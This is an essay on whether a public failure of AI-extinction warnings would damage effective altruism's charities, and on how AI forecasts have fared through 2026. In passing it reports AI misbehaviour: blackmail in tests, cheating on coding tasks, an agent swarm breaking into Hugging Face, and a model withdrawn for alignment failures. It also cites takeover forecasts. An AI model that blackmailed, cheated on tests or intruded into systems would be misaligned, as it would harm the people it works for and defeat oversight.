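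Yudkowsky and Soares cited behaviour in existing systems, such as blackmailing people in tests and cheating on coding tasks, as evidence that AI systems acquire alien drives. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail and cheating are typical human behaviour. One reader answered that a system can be dangerous without alien motives, since a superintelligent human with selfish motives would be dangerous too. Others argued that some of the relevant behaviour may not appear until systems are much more capable, and that a logical argument about a future machine can be sound before anyone can test it.

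That last reply is correct, but it doesn't help a warner gain trust. In the Bayesian example, a quiet period changed the audience's opinion because the calibrated warner and the alarmist gave it different probabilities. If both theories predict that everything will look fine until the end, quiet years aren't evidence for either. Ten of them would give people no reason to change their minds, whether they began by finding Yudkowsky and Soares persuasive or by thinking them cranks.

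A related objection concerns the probability assigned to a warning. Grace's rule works with any *L*, and the loss in human extinction is enormous. If that loss is a million times the burden of a warning, the rule permits 999,999 false alarms, so almost any warning passes if the warner can attach some small probability to it. The philosopher David Thorstad criticises this kind of reasoning in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He objects to people who defend large claims about the long-term future, including claims of high near-term risk from AI, by saying that even a 1% chance of their being true would be enough. He replies that most bold claims about the distant future deserve probabilities far below 1%, so anyone who gives a bold claim as much as 1% needs to argue for that figure. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and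 forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the philosophers Thorstad criticises, responded that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, so Thorstad cannot assume that his own starting point is correct and that everyone else must argue for theirs. Chappell also noted that people insure their homes against fires they don't expect to happen.

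Chappell is right that neither side gets to choose the starting point. But home insurance is a good example partly because insurers have records of how many houses burn down, and nobody has such records for extinction by AI. Thorstad's objection therefore weakens Grace's argument somewhat. The arithmetic is unaffected, but anyone who wants credit for a sound 1% warning has to show where the 1% came from.

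### Audiences that do not hear the number

The public may misunderstand even a well-supported probability. Woods herself predicts that the media will drop the nuance and that people will hear that something is certain to go terribly wrong very soon. The people giving the warnings seem to expect the same. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people are reluctant to warn of unlikely, large-scale disasters because they fear blame if nothing happens.

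The problem is worse if, as in Plant's village, many boys are crying wolf. One reader of the 2025 forum essay put the chance of doom from AGI at about 90%. This reader expected to be accused of crying wolf if humanity survived, and accepted the damage to their reputation because one-in-ten outcomes aren't all that rare. They also argued that hedged language seldom produces urgent political action. They may be right, but if listeners confuse one forecaster with another, as Krueger complains they already do, they will also blame someone who said 5%, and that person's low estimate will no longer protect them.

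Grace's readers disagreed about how to respond. One said that if people overreact to false alarms, that is a valid reason to keep quiet about some dangers and save one's credibility for when it matters most. But the same reader took Grace's point to be that people should stop overreacting, and that essays like hers might persuade some of them to. Another suggested that predictions without a timetable would be safest, since nobody could prove them wrong. A third replied that audiences treat people who make only vague predictions as useless and give them little credit even when one comes true.

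Grace proposes that people collect detailed records of the predictions a person or movement has made and grade them properly. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. If the event doesn't happen, a 10% warning scores 0.01 and a 90% warning scores 0.81. Grading people individually would also keep one person from being blamed for another's mistakes.

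Such records would help, but they would build up slowly if they contained only warnings of rare disasters. In the earlier example, the chance that the 10% warner is calibrated falls to about 5% only after about 30 independent quiet periods. A useful record would have to include many smaller predictions that can be checked sooner, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year or what kinds of accident they will cause. Even then, someone who correctly predicts how fast AI improves could still be wrong about whether it will escape human control.

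A commenter on Woods's parable, weeatquince, suggested borrowing instead from counter-terrorism, where officials monitor threats continuously and agree in advance what they will do at each level of alert. A warning would then trigger a response proportionate to the danger, and the villagers would not have to decide each time whether to run or stay in bed.

Both proposals only work if people use them. One of Grace's readers was surprised that people who make millions of dollars forecasting military events on the prediction market Polymarket don't seem to get prestigious consulting jobs. If governments show so little interest in the track records of people who forecast wars, someone deciding whether to keep giving to a malaria charity is unlikely to check AI researchers' Brier scores.

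## The view that reputations can be kept apart by cause

On the third view, the other causes could survive a public failure of the AI warnings largely unharmed, even if people judged the warnings unfairly. A reputation is what an audience believes about an organisation's work, and malaria charities, farm-animal campaigns and AI forecasters have different audiences and offer different evidence. If donors to a malaria charity are unlikely to check AI researchers' track records, they may be just as unlikely to hold those researchers' mistakes against the charity.

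GiveWell's *Frequently Asked Questions* says its researchers look for strong evidence, cost-effectiveness and room for more funding, none of which depends on when AGI arrives. Farm-animal campaigners can point to the promises they have won from food companies. Coefficient Giving (2025) credits its grants with improving the lives of over 3 billion farm animals, largely through those promises, and its health grants with saving over 100,000 lives. These are a funder's estimates of its own success and may be too high, but a wrong forecast about AI wouldn't make them less accurate.

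The argument assumes that donors look at the evidence, or trust someone who has. When GiveWell explains why people should believe its recommendations, it first cites its reputation among journalists, scholars, charity professionals and donors, and then the full publication of its research. Many donors presumably rely on the reputation alone. But that reputation is GiveWell's own. Someone who trusts GiveWell because a newspaper praised its work on malaria has no reason to think less of it when an AI forecaster turns out to be wrong, unless they see the two as parts of the same movement.

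Surveys find that most people have never heard of effective altruism, so for many donors the causes are already separate. Bouchard proposes giving the poverty movement and the AI movement different names, which would also separate the causes for people who do know of effective altruism.

### What the causes could separate

Causes can keep their distance from one another to different degrees, and each step leaves something connected.

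| What the causes separate | What this prevents | What still connects them |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Donors reading about bed nets don't meet an AI forecast in the same appeal | The same people may make both appeals |
| Spokespeople | A forecaster's mistake doesn't embarrass the person asking for malaria donations | Both may speak under the movement's name |
| Names | Bad news about "effective altruism" doesn't name the charity | One legal body may run both projects |
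| Legal bodies | One project's debts and lawsuits don't fall on the other | One donor may pay for both |
| Donors | A funder who gives up on AI, or on the movement, doesn't take the other cause's money away | Shared history, and people who have worked on both |

Organisations don't have to take these steps in order, and few have taken all of them.

### New names

Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals, began in 2012 as Effective Animal Activism, a division of 80,000 Hours. It took its present name in 2013, when it merged with another charity and moved from discussing tactics towards research and education. The change had nothing to do with AI, and it didn't end the charity's association with effective altruism. Its FAQ page lists the Centre for Effective Altruism, GiveWell, Giving What We Can and Peter Singer among those who recommend it, and thanks Open Philanthropy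 and the movement's Animal Welfare Fund for funding. (Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, so parts of the page may be out of date.) EA Forum's *Animal Charity Evaluators* puts Open Philanthropy's support at over $2.2 million by November 2023. The charity treats its connection with the movement as a credential, which would be worth less if the movement lost its standing.

GiveWell took a similar attitude in its early years, writing in *Effective altruism* (2013) that it was "proud to be part of" the new movement. But that was long before AI dominated the movement's career advice, so it would be unfair to read the statement as an endorsement of what came later.

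Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its stated reasons for the change include neither effective altruism nor AI. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had begun to work with many donors, but outsiders still thought of it as another name for Good Ventures. People also confused it with better-known bodies, and some journalists had thought it was part of OpenAI. Many inside the organisation felt that "Open" no longer suited a funder that had stopped publishing notes from nearly every conversation with experts. The organisation may also have wanted to escape a damaged brand, and it might not say so if it did. But "Open Philanthropy" didn't mention effective altruism either, so dropping the name was a poor way to escape the association.

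In the same announcement, Coefficient Giving made a less conspicuous change that matters more here, turning its internal programmes into funds, each with its own page, featured grants and list of donors who agree to be named. A donor who wants to reduce lead poisoning can join a fund for that alone. The Lead Exposure Action Fund, which already worked this way, had raised over $125 million from a dozen partners for a problem to which philanthropists had previously given $10–15 million a year.

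The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million with Open Philanthropy's advice, mostly to global health. These donors evidently didn't mind that their adviser also funded AI safety research. This is only modest evidence that reputations can be kept apart, because the AI warnings had not publicly failed when the donors gave, and a connection with AI is easier to tolerate than a connection with an embarrassing mistake about AI.

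That connection was still easy to see under the new name. The Chronicle listed global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community in one sentence about what the founders had funded. Berger's essay on the change covers lead poisoning, factory farms and AI in one paragraph.

### Separate charities in one movement

GiveWell and Open Philanthropy became separate organisations in 2017 because, Open Philanthropy explained, they used very different criteria and processes to look for good grants. They now have separate money, staff and governing bodies, according to GiveWell (2017, updated December 2025). But Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures limit their support for GiveWell's operations to 20% of its operating expenses. The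 limit keeps GiveWell's payroll from depending on one funder, but it doesn't cover the grants that GiveWell directs to charities, for which Coefficient Giving has committed $1 billion. GiveWell says the two organisations also share donors and sometimes evaluate grants together.

Giving What We Can came closer to naming reputation as a problem when it announced in December 2023 that it would leave Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed more than ten projects, including 80,000 Hours. One of its reasons was to "better manage our own legal and reputational risks". It didn't say which risks, but the collapse of FTX a year earlier was a more obvious candidate than AI forecasts. When Giving What We Can (2024) announced that the separation was complete, it listed benefits related to governance, costs and faster processing of donations, but not reputation.

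Giving What We Can had left a legal body but remained part of the movement. It describes itself as "participating in the project of effective altruism" and aims to introduce its donors to the wider community. It says many of its members already belong to that community, and its *Outreach/education related to effective giving or effective altruism* presents community building as promising to fund. If the movement's name lost its appeal, Giving What We Can would be among the first to suffer, regardless of who its trustees were.

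Projects including 80,000 Hours have been leaving Effective Ventures, the British umbrella charity, which expects to wind down in 2026 or later (*Trustees' Report*, 2025). Separate boards can each decide how much to say about AI, and a legal claim against one organisation need not tie up the others. But donors seldom know which organisation runs a website. Someone inclined to blame Giving What We Can for a forecast by 80,000 Hours probably won't change their mind after learning that the two have different trustees.

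### A donor's attempt to draw a line

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grants, saying its leaders were overextended. When Berger shared the news on the movement's forum, commenters said these areas included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and the possible moral status of digital minds.

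Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, suspected "limited capacity" was a euphemism. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, he guessed Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to avoid grants that harmed their public reputation or were "weird" in ways that might cause them further problems. Moskovitz replied that this was basically right, and that he thought such work harmed "the movement/EA brand" too. He later took the comment back because he felt readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing with. He wrote that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because the grants also used up energy, attention and political influence, and he felt responsible for whatever his money supported.

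Moskovitz never said that AI warnings were hurting global health or farm-animal work. His example of damage to the brand was entirely within AI. Research on digital minds, he said, might make people think that AI safety was about conscious machines, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He said that AI safety deserved more of his resources. He came closest to describing spillover across the movement when he wrote that, as his foundation expanded into more and more areas, he saw the movement "becoming less and less appealing to other funders". He believed the two were related, but his example of an area he lacked conviction about was insect welfare, not AI safety.

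Others in the discussion did blame AI. One commenter said that most of the past year's hostile coverage had been about FTX, billionaire philanthropy, or work that Good Ventures would continue to fund, especially on AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be plenty of negative attention. If the commenter was right about the coverage, the withdrawal was a poor test of whether reputations can be kept apart by cause, because Good Ventures stopped funding areas that had attracted little bad press and kept funding AI risk work, which had attracted the most.

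Moskovitz's experience had made him doubt that he could distance himself from a grant. He had once suggested giving money to an independent body that would choose the recipients, so that critics would hold that body responsible. His team told him this was naive. He said many people in San Francisco revile him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, although he never voted for Boudin. The only link was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that backed Boudin in later years. A public clarification helped only a little. Having a second large foundation in the movement hadn't protected him either, because after FTX fell, outsiders saw him as another follower of its founder's worldview.

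In both cases, people blamed a funder. For AI warnings to hurt a malaria charity this way, blame would have to pass from the forecasters to their funder and then to the charity, a different grantee. Moskovitz gives no example of this, such as people in San Francisco who stopped giving to malaria charities because of Boudin.

However, a funder's own decisions can spread reputational damage from one cause to another. According to an answer in a forum thread whose title begins *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, Good Ventures had paid for much of the recent work of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, including studies of shrimp and farmed insects. Another foundation agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. In a podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka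 claimed that Open Philanthropy's staff had come to need projects whose reputational risk was *obviously* low, because they had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warn that the episode is one-sided, but if Habryka is even partly right, one cautious donor can do some of the harm that people fear from a hostile public before the public has reacted.

Having more large donors would limit that danger. Moore's estimates for 2025 imply that Coefficient Giving supplied about a third of the movement's money for global health and about half of its money for animals, so a change of mind by that funder would be serious for both. But a commenter in the Good Ventures discussion argued that when many people hand out money, nobody can stop the grants that embarrass everyone else, and thought that FTX's fast spending had already had this effect. The commenter thought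 the movement would probably have to choose between better public relations and a wider range of funders. Moskovitz still preferred more funders, who would share the work of explaining and defending grants.

Good Ventures partly reversed its decision in October 2025, when it became open again to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre groups working on AI policy.

### AI safety groups that leave the name behind

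The AI side might separate itself from the rest of effective altruism. Groups such as Redwood Research and MIRI don't have "effective altruism" in their names, and people who call themselves only "adjacent" to the movement have already distanced themselves from it somewhat. Moskovitz thought the rationality community, the circle around LessWrong that has long worried about AI, need not be "inextricably linked" to everything else effective altruism does.

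Some organisations have their own reasons to distance themselves from effective altruism, including the collapse of FTX and politics. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles funders and advocacy groups, describes Coefficient Giving as left-of-center. That label is unlikely to help a group trying to persuade Republican officials to regulate AI, even if the group takes Coefficient Giving's money. Some friendly organisations have told at least one of the movement's national groups that they don't want to be publicly associated with it because of how their own audiences, especially in the United States, see the name "effective altruism".

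If enough AI groups leave effective altruism, malaria charities could get much of the protection they need without changing anything themselves. A failed forecast would then hurt the reputation of "AI safety", and fewer people would connect it with bed nets. This would work better if the groups left early. A group that drops the name in 2030, just as its forecasts start to look bad, will still be tied to it by years of articles, and may look as if it is fleeing. A group also cannot control what others call it. One commenter complained that news articles still describe Lighthaven, a venue associated with Habryka's organisation, as belonging to effective altruism, whether or not the movement's main funder supports it.

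### Links that anyone can find

The most obvious objection to separation is that anyone who looks can find the links between the organizations. Animal Charity Evaluators states in its own history that it started inside 80,000 Hours, which now works mainly on AGI. GiveWell names the people who sit on both its board and Coefficient Giving's. A reporter writing in 2031 about the failure of the AI warnings could work out in an afternoon how all the organizations are connected.

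But few donors will ever look, and most of those who read such an article would still have to decide that the connection mattered. The more serious danger is that they will think someone tried to hide it. A charity that conceals its connections gives people reason to doubt its other statements, including its figures for lives saved. In the Good Ventures discussion, a commenter warned that using extra layers of organisation to avoid association with something you support reduces trust. A possible example of such suspicion is InfluenceWatch's profile, which faults Coefficient Giving's announcement of its new name for not acknowledging a related non-profit that Tuna had formed the year before. The omission may have an innocent explanation, but critics who already distrust an organisation will object without waiting to hear one.

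However, separation doesn't require concealment. A malaria charity can leave AI out of its appeals and still answer honestly when someone asks who funds it. GiveWell already does this on its page about Coefficient Giving. Such openness guards against a scandal over secrecy, but critics can still use the link.

### What the causes give one another

Causes that separate also lose the people they send each other. Animal Charity Evaluators exists because someone at a careers organisation noticed that nobody was giving evidence-based advice to donors who cared about animals. Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell, and Amodei took the Giving What We Can pledge long before he ran Anthropic. If Giving What We Can had recruited only people interested in malaria, or the AI safety groups had not shared their supporters with other causes, some of this would not have happened.

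This loss differs from charity to charity, and the charities with the most to fear from the movement's reputation may also lose the most by leaving. Suppose a charity raises $10 million a year, $2 million of it from people who found it through effective altruism. If cutting all ties with the movement costs it a quarter of that $2 million, it loses $500,000 a year from the start. If it stays, suppose it has a 30% chance of losing half of the $2 million after a public failure of the AI warnings. That is an expected loss of $300,000 a year, and it comes later, so with these invented figures the charity should stay. But if there is also a 30% chance that the association will drive away donors who give a tenth of the other $8 million, the expected loss from staying rises to $540,000 a year, and the charity should leave.

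Some members would object to separation even if it cost no money. Berger calls the choice of cause the most important decision a philanthropist makes, and choosing well requires someone to compare causes that have little in common. In the Good Ventures discussion, an animal advocate argued that the movement's best work for animals came from its willingness to take strange ideas seriously. The advocate wrote that other groups were campaigning for chickens before effective altruists arrived, but that only the movement's tolerance for odd arguments made it possible to fund work such as stunning farmed shrimp. On this account, the movement might never have funded the shrimp work if it had split into respectable single-cause charities in 2012.

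Yet the same advocate thought animal and health groups should distance themselves from effective altruism where its reputation put them at risk, and preferred this to one funder imposing a single public-relations strategy on everybody. The advocate's example was Wild Animal Initiative, a research group that grew out of the movement's stranger discussions and that most outsiders now see as an ordinary scientific organisation. Organisations can start from ideas in a community that compares causes, then find their own names and supporters. The fund for reducing lead exposure developed in a similar way. Coefficient Giving chose lead exposure by comparing it with other problems, and donors could then join without taking a view on the others.

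This arrangement still needs somebody to maintain the shared community that the successful groups leave. 80,000 Hours has already reduced its part in that work. If the health and animal groups also step back, the people still using the effective altruism name will increasingly be those who work on AI. Giving What We Can and other organisations that use the name to recruit donors for every cause will then be more exposed to those people's mistakes.

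## Whether AI warnings will be judged to have failed

In 2023, as leading AI scientists and company heads were signing public statements about extinction, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies catastrophic risks at Cambridge, worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI capable of ending humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. He described a possible 2028 in which AI has brought many benefits, some harms and nothing close to a catastrophe. In this scenario, the alarm of 2023 looks as silly as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report that many people remember as a failed prophecy of collapse. Politicians who felt foolish the first time are then harder to persuade, even though the dangerous period is only just starting.

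He recommended saying plainly that nobody knew when such AI would arrive and that it could easily take more than a decade. He also advised against picking fights with researchers who study AI's present harms, because in five years those researchers would quite likely seem to have been right.

Some readers thought he was too gloomy. One expected that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years off, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this plausible or even likely. But another reader thought people would enjoy the benefits of that progress, see no large disasters and complain that the doomers had slowed down something wonderful. This reader expected ordinary training methods to keep chatbots from going rogue in the meantime.

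One commenter's casual impression was that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change had held the public's attention for decades, although the worst outcomes they warned of had not happened. Another said that defenders of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, had made specific predictions about what repeal would do. Nearly all of them had failed, and the commenter had never seen anyone suffer for it. If that is right, failed predictions do little damage unless somebody has a reason to remind people of them, but opponents of AI warnings have both a reason to do so and an audience.

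### The White House's verdict in August 2025

Two of those opponents worked in the White House. On 9 August 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but that five American companies were instead overtaking one another with models of similar ability. The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the argument in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), although he was pleased with GPT-5. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), the main lesson of the post was that the fear of a single dominant model now looked far-fetched.

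Sacks had a better argument than his colleague Sriram Krishnan, who said events had disproved imminent AGI. Sacks named a prediction, compared it with what had happened, and added that the race was dynamic and "this could change". He was also right that the companies were close together. But *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of a runaway leader, doesn't have the leader pull away until 2027. *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes a reply to Krishnan that OpenAI had chosen to give the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model. It could have given the name to another model, which had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

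The public may not have shared the White House's view. In the same month, Wong (2025) wrote in The Atlantic, in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, that the people giving the warnings were becoming harder to dismiss. By November, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. He seems to have thought that events had refuted the warnings but that people still believed them.

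### The change of mood in 2026

A year later the same White House hosted a lunch where the heads of the big technology companies all signed an accord on AI safety. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188* that the accord was only "morally binding" but gave the companies permission to meet and agree on safety standards.

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to coordinate the pace of its progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. OpenAI then had to withdraw a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures. AI systems were also becoming much more capable. In late November, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's AI, Claude, and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

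Mowshowitz has worried about AI for years, so he isn't a neutral judge of public opinion. Signing an accord that nobody can enforce also commits a company to little. Still, the White House probably wouldn't have held that lunch if everyone there had thought the warnings had been refuted.

Events have partly supported each reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh. The White House's reaction in 2025 was close to what the pessimistic reader had predicted. In 2026, visible progress helped keep the concern credible, as the optimist had expected, but so did misbehavior by AI agents, which the pessimist had thought training would prevent. Ó hÉigeartaigh's own scenario remains untested, because it concerned a world in which dangerous AI is still decades away, and 2028 hasn't arrived.

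### Credit for being right

Dylan Matthews published his retraction on 15 April 2026, before most of these events. He wrote that he had gone wrong in 2015 by distrusting anything that sounded like futurism and by assuming that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements about it and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks those groups are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. As evidence that the AI community predicts better, he cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 were very accurate except that they expected AI companies to earn much less than they did.

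This claim is narrower than his title, *The AI people have been right a lot*, might suggest. Matthews credits these people with seeing that AI might improve quickly and matter enormously, but says they disagreed, and still do, about how dangerous it is. He also admits that similar speculation led an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, badly astray. That matters because people remember the groups whose wild ideas came true and forget most of the others, so one success is weaker evidence for a style of reasoning than it looks.

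In the comments, Henry, who wished the movement had stuck to malaria nets, doubted that its work on AI had made the technology any safer. He argued that films such as *The Terminator* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines, and that companies would have studied how their models work anyway because customers don't want a black box. Someone who had once expected AI to come to nothing replied that this was a different debate. For that reader, accepting that the forecasters had been right about AI's trajectory was already "a huge update", and enough to side with Matthews. A defender of the safety work listed government safety institutes and independent testing groups that the movement had helped to staff. Another commenter suggested that early safety advocates may have started the AI race sooner by introducing DeepMind's founders to one another and encouraging the creation of OpenAI.

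The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar accusation publicly in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that people who proclaimed AGI was near gave the AI companies free publicity and convinced governments that they had to have the technology. If this view spreads, people could decide that the warnings had failed even if every forecast of AI progress came true, because the warnings were meant to make AI safer. Marcus also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who thinks the doomers' forecasts have almost all been wrong.

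### Three kinds of forecast

Mock and Matthews can hardly both be right unless they are judging different predictions. AI warnings include forecasts about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will behave, and whether they will cause a catastrophe, and a person can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

The forecasts of capability are the easiest to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the quantities forecast in *AI 2027* was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model scored 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted that the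 leading company would be three to nine months ahead, but the 2026 review found a lead of at most two months, which supports Sacks.

People who grade their own forecasts may be generous, but the AI-2027 forecasters set aside a more favorable figure. Averaging all 15 predictions separately gave 75%, which they didn't use because seven of the 15 were about computing power. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that the developments the scenario predicted for August 2025 arrived in September.

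The group's expectations have since moved in both directions.

| Date | What the AI 2027 team expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with median estimates somewhat later |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI that can program autonomously in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
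| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again |
| November 2026 | An AI researcher better than any human team, probably in 2027 |

The rows describe different milestones, so they don't form one continuous series. The April and August changes come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

The last change followed a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with 1.3 to 3 times as fast also plausible, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance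 of so large a speed-up by November at under 4%. Their model had been seriously wrong, this time because it predicted too little acceleration.

Naam reads the evidence differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI, he found that the systems succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and nine minutes at Google. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real tasks that AI can do by a factor of more than 100. He also complains that Anthropic made METR redact its most compelling evidence, so nobody outside can check it. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that the next step will come as soon as 2027. They don't refute METR's, because AI that manages only short tasks could still speed up research a good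 deal if it does enormous numbers of them.

Forecasts that AI systems would misbehave have been fairly accurate. The Hugging Face intrusion and the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra are the kind of trouble safety researchers had predicted, and *AI 2027* had said that an AI trained to write code and browse the web would make a good hacker. *AI 2027* was too optimistic in predicting that by late 2025 AI products would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. It now lists xAI's chatbot calling itself MechaHitler as a possible counterexample.

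These incidents don't settle whether more capable systems would try to seize control, or whether people could stop them. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that, unlike predictions about benchmarks and revenue, the claim that a model is aligned can't be graded until something goes badly wrong.

The forecasts of catastrophe have neither come true nor failed. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at about 70% on the current course, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in November that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it realistic but unlikely that humanity will lose control during 2027. These people's being right about how fast AI improves is some reason to listen to them about the danger, but Kokotajlo's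 70% also depends on judgements about motives and safeguards that no benchmark has tested.

### How a quiet decade would look

If no catastrophe comes, the public's verdict will depend partly on why.

A stall in AI progress would look worst for the people who gave dates, and something similar has already happened on a small scale. When the *AI 2027* team lengthened its estimates, Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* presented this as breaking news and said that Krishnan was angry at having been misled. In Hungary, the headline of Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) said that AI was not developing fast enough and the end of the world had to be postponed. In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* also said that the end was coming later.

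Kokotajlo protested that his estimates had been later than 2027 from the start. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had added a note to *AI 2027* in November explaining that 2027 was only their most likely year, but it did little good. In December, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) described both the scenario and Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which sets no deadline, as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

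All this followed a delay of a few years in a forecast. A stall lasting into the 2030s would bring far more of it, and forecasters now have more to lose because they have just moved their dates earlier. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark now also expects self-improving AI in 2027 rather than 2028. If 2027 passes without it, journalists can write the same story again about more famous people. Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters are right to expect AI sooner, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

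If AGI arrived and proved manageable, the verdict would be more mixed. The forecasters would have foreseen something that most experts and institutions missed, and people living with machines that can do any office job would be unlikely to call concern about AI baseless. But those people would also be using a technology every day that Kokotajlo had given a 70% chance of ending in catastrophe. The complaint that doomers held back something wonderful would be most persuasive in this case, especially if governments had delayed useful products for safety.

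Serious harm short of catastrophe would probably divide people along existing lines. After a large cyberattack by AI agents, those who had feared losing control of AI would call it a first sign of that, and their critics would say that the world had coped. Those who had warned about cybercrime, misinformation and faked pornography all along would have the strongest claim to have been right. Marcus complains that melodrama about superintelligence draws attention away from these problems.

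### The year-2000 bug

The remaining possibility is that people avert the disaster. The best-known precedent is the year-2000 bug. To save scarce memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, such as 65 for 1965. Software written this way might read 2000 as 1900 and then miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates, or stop working.

In the late 1990s, companies and governments searched their programs for dates. They expanded some two-digit years to four digits and handled others with a cheaper repair called windowing, in which a program might read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. They also replaced old equipment and tested systems by setting the clocks forward. The US Commerce Department estimated that the work cost about $100 billion in the United States, and worldwide estimates ran to several hundred billion.

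Electricity supplies kept working on 1 January 2000. The Y2K repairs had missed some faults, and one did real harm. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But people had heard predictions of blackouts and grounded aircraft, and some had stockpiled food, so the actual failures looked trivial. Many concluded that the warnings had been a hoax. Some of the consultants who gave them had earned a great deal from the repairs, which added to the suspicion. Countries such as Italy and Russia, which had done much less to prepare, seemed to come through almost as well.

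Later assessments differed on whether the Y2K repairs had been worthwhile. The US Senate committee that had overseen the preparations judged that they were, in a final report titled *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary, because small businesses and whole countries that had done little suffered few serious failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that those places relied less on old, custom-built software and benefited from fixes that suppliers had made for everybody. Both accounts are probably partly right. The fault was real, and banks would have been reckless to ignore it, but checking every machine regardless of its importance cost more than it saved.

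People who warned about the Y2K bug got a reputation for scaremongering, even though it should have been easy to recognise as an averted disaster. Everyone knew the date, anyone with the code could find the fault, and an engineer could move a test machine's clock forward and watch it fail. People could also compare those who had made repairs with those who hadn't.

An averted AI disaster would be much harder to demonstrate. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so nobody will know what it would have done in public. If developers or governments slow AI down and nothing terrible happens, most people will see the slowdown as a stall, and critics will say that AI was never going to be dangerous. Comparing developers that took precautions with those that didn't would also help less, since a single developer that ignored the precautions might cause the catastrophe for everyone.

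### What could count as failure

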